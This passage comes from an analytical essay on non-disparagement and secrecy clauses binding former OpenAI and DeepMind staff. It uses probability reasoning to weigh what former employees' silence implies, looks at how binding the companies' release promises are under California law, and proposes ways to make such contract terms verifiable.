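P(bound, given silence) = *b* ÷ [*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)]

When the compilers counted, at most a dozen people on the canary list had spoken up, including the five confirmed releases. If 80% of the roughly 500 people listed were free to speak, that dozen would be about 3% of those free, and a person's silence would raise the chance that they were bound from 20% to 20.5%. One released employee suggested that, apart from having no wish to criticise OpenAI, people may not want to associate themselves publicly with a controversy or may still be deciding what to say.

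Silence is stronger evidence of a ban on criticism when the person has a good reason to speak. Another participant expected ordinary employees to say nothing, but was surprised that people who worked on AI policy and evaluations were also silent, because such a ban seemed to disqualify them from those jobs. If half of the people in those jobs who are free to criticize would say so, silence raises the chance that someone is bound to 33%. The chance rises further if a journalist asks directly and the person declines to answer, since that would have been an easy opportunity to say they are free.

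The initial estimate that someone is bound by a clause can matter more than that person's silence. A co-founder who left with a good lawyer, for example, may well have a mutual clause. If the chance of that is 50%, and only 10% of people who are free to speak do so, the co-founder's silence raises the chance to just 53%.

The calculation changes if some bound people say they are free. They needn't be lying. Before October 2026, a DeepMind researcher who had forgotten the clause in her joining papers might honestly have said that nothing stopped her from criticising Google. If *m* is the share of bound people who wrongly say they are free, the formulas become

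P(bound, given silence) = *b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)]

P(bound, given that she says she is free) = *bm* ÷ [*bm* + (1 − *b*)*s*]

Suppose one of the 20 bound people makes this mistake, so *m* is 5%. The figures for silence barely change, falling from 22% to 21% and from 71% to 70%. But a person who says she is free may now be wrong. If 10% of free people speak, nine people say they are free and one of them is wrong, an error rate of 11%. If 90% speak, one in 73 is wrong. Someone who says "I checked my contract and it has no such clause" is therefore more convincing than someone who only says she is free.

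A former employee's criticism of the company is weaker evidence that she is free to speak than either statement is. Liguori criticised Google while the clause bound her, and a more cautious person might make only the criticisms she thinks the company will tolerate.

If former staff regularly published what they could about their nondisclosure agreements, outsiders could infer more from a person's silence. A reader of *OpenAI Fallout* proposed a dated statement, updated at least once a year, that its author had signed no contract whose existence they had to keep secret. Another reader listed the only nondisclosure agreement he could remember signing, which DeepMind had required around 2017 before letting him into its London office for lunch.

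A company could try to defeat this with future agreements that require people to keep saying they are free to speak. The warrant canary relies partly on the US government having much less power to compel speech than to forbid it, and a participant in the canary discussion doubted that private contracts face a similar limit. But it is hard to imagine a company suing a former employee for not falsely saying she is free to speak.

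### How should people read a company's wording?

OpenAI's May 2024 announcement covered its "standard" departure papers. The company decides what counts as standard, and a reader can't tell how many people had different papers.

The exception for cases where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual" depends on the non-disparagement clause itself. To check whether the exception covers her, a former employee should look in that clause for a promise by the company not to disparage her. She might think she is covered because the opening of OpenAI's General Release refers to "mutual covenants and promises", but that phrase almost certainly didn't trigger the exception.

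The verb also affects whether a statement releases anyone. According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI said "we'll release former employees", which promises a release without clearly giving one. The emails that followed differed. In one, quoted in the discussion of the canary list, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". In another, to someone who had worked there in 2017, it wrote that it "is releasing you" from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision. The second email releases its recipient from those provisions, while the first states only an intention, though it covers the whole agreement, presumably including the secrecy clause.

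IBTimes UK quotes Google's phrase "new hires", which excludes everyone who had already signed. The phrase comes without a date, so readers can't tell from it who counts as new.

### Would a promise not to enforce hold up?

Mowshowitz was among those who doubted that OpenAI's emails were legally binding. Besides the lack of payment, he noted that the sender might not have had the authority to change a contract, and that a company that doesn't "intend" to enforce a clause can change its mind.

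The lack of payment matters least, because section 1541 doesn't require any for a written release (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). But the wording has to be explicit, especially if the company gets nothing in return, according to *Release Agreement (CA)*, a drafting guide for lawyers (McGinity, 2018). "Is releasing you" probably meets that standard, but "does not intend to enforce" may not.

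Someone who received the weaker wording would still have two arguments. She could argue that OpenAI had waived the clause, meaning it had knowingly given up its right to use it. She could also rely on estoppel, a rule that stops a party from going back on its word after someone has reasonably acted on it. California's rules on changing written contracts, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1698*, leave room for both arguments. This weakens the objection, which Barnes also raised, that both parties must sign any amendment to the General Release. The same paragraph of the release lets a party waive a provision, but waiving one provision doesn't waive any other unless the waiver says so. A waiver of the ban on criticism could therefore leave the secrecy clause in force.

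A company may also be able to withdraw a waiver. Public.Law's *Commercial Code section 2209* sets out California's rule for sales of goods, which lets a party reinstate a future obligation it has waived if it gives reasonable notice, unless that would be unjust because the other side has relied on the waiver. The rule doesn't govern employment contracts, but a court might well reason the same way. That would leave her in much the same position as DeepMind's former staff under English law.

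DeepMind's staff would also have trouble proving what Google promised, because Google made the promise in an internal message. Liguori and Kirsch had already left and did not receive it, so they would have to argue that they could rely on a press account. Current employees can read the message but will lose access when they leave, and keeping a copy might breach their duty of confidentiality. Anyone planning to leave should ask Google to repeat the promise in a letter to them.

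Even a good defence can be expensive. Under paragraph 20 of OpenAI's General Release, each side pays half the cost of arbitration, and the loser pays the winner's legal fees except where the law forbids it. A former employee who is confident of winning therefore still risks paying OpenAI's legal fees as well as her own. The arbitrator can also order her to stop speaking, as one did in Wynn-Williams's case.

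She might not need the promise if the original clause was invalid. A commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* thought the agreement was "completely unenforceable", because contract law generally doesn't let one side impose new terms on the other without promising something in return. But the commenter had not seen the contract or researched California law. Barnes, who had signed it, later got legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. That is better evidence, but a signer could still owe damages if the advice was wrong.

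Barnes also thought it would be totally against OpenAI's interests to sue anyone over reasonable safety criticism. This disincentive is probably a former employee's best protection in practice, but it depends on the company caring about bad publicity. Meta took action against Wynn-Williams even though the dispute helped make her book famous.

### What would make the terms easier to verify?

A company could publish its standard employment and separation agreements for each country, and keep old versions online with their dates. This would have few drawbacks for the company, since the templates contain no research secrets, although lawyers for unhappy employees would search them for mistakes. Publication would have exposed DeepMind's clause to anyone who read the British contract. But it would not reveal negotiated agreements, and a company could move terms it wanted to hide into those.

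Individual release letters would help former staff who are already bound. Each letter should name the clauses it ends, including the secrecy clause, and be signed by someone with the authority to do so. A company would have to trace people who left years ago, and old contact details are unreliable, as Wynn-Williams's account of her missed hearing suggests. An outsider would see a letter only if the recipient chose to share it.

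A standing right to disclose terms would probably achieve the most for the least money. Every contract would let the employee publish any clause that restricts what she can say. One person bound by such a clause could then expose a template, as Kirsch did, without breaching her contract. Anthropic's current policy goes part of the way by letting people reveal that a non-disparagement clause exists. The right would have to override the confidentiality clause, which may also cover contract terms, as OpenAI's did.

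The usual objection to a right to publish is that both sides of a settlement may want privacy, for example after a harassment complaint. A company could address most of this concern by keeping the payment and the facts of the dispute confidential. Some people would still prefer not to publish anything, and the right wouldn't require them to.

An independent auditor could read contracts that nobody wants to publish and report how many contain a ban, how many are mutual and how many people the company has released. If one contract in 20 contained a ban, a random sample of 60 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. But a random sample can easily miss rare agreements with senior people. If five out of 1,000 former employees had mutual clauses, a sample of 60 would miss all five nearly three times out of four. The auditor should therefore read every senior person's agreement, although this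 would cost more and intrude on those people's privacy. Readers might also distrust an auditor whom the company had chosen and paid.

A regulator can demand documents whether or not the company cooperates. The National Labor Relations Board's case against Meta produced a public ruling on agreements that more than 7,000 people had signed. But such cases are slow and may not produce a public result. The complaint about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) apparently hasn't produced one so far. Each regulator also checks contracts only against the laws it enforces, so the SEC could approve a contract that lets people report to it but bans them from criticising the company anywhere else.
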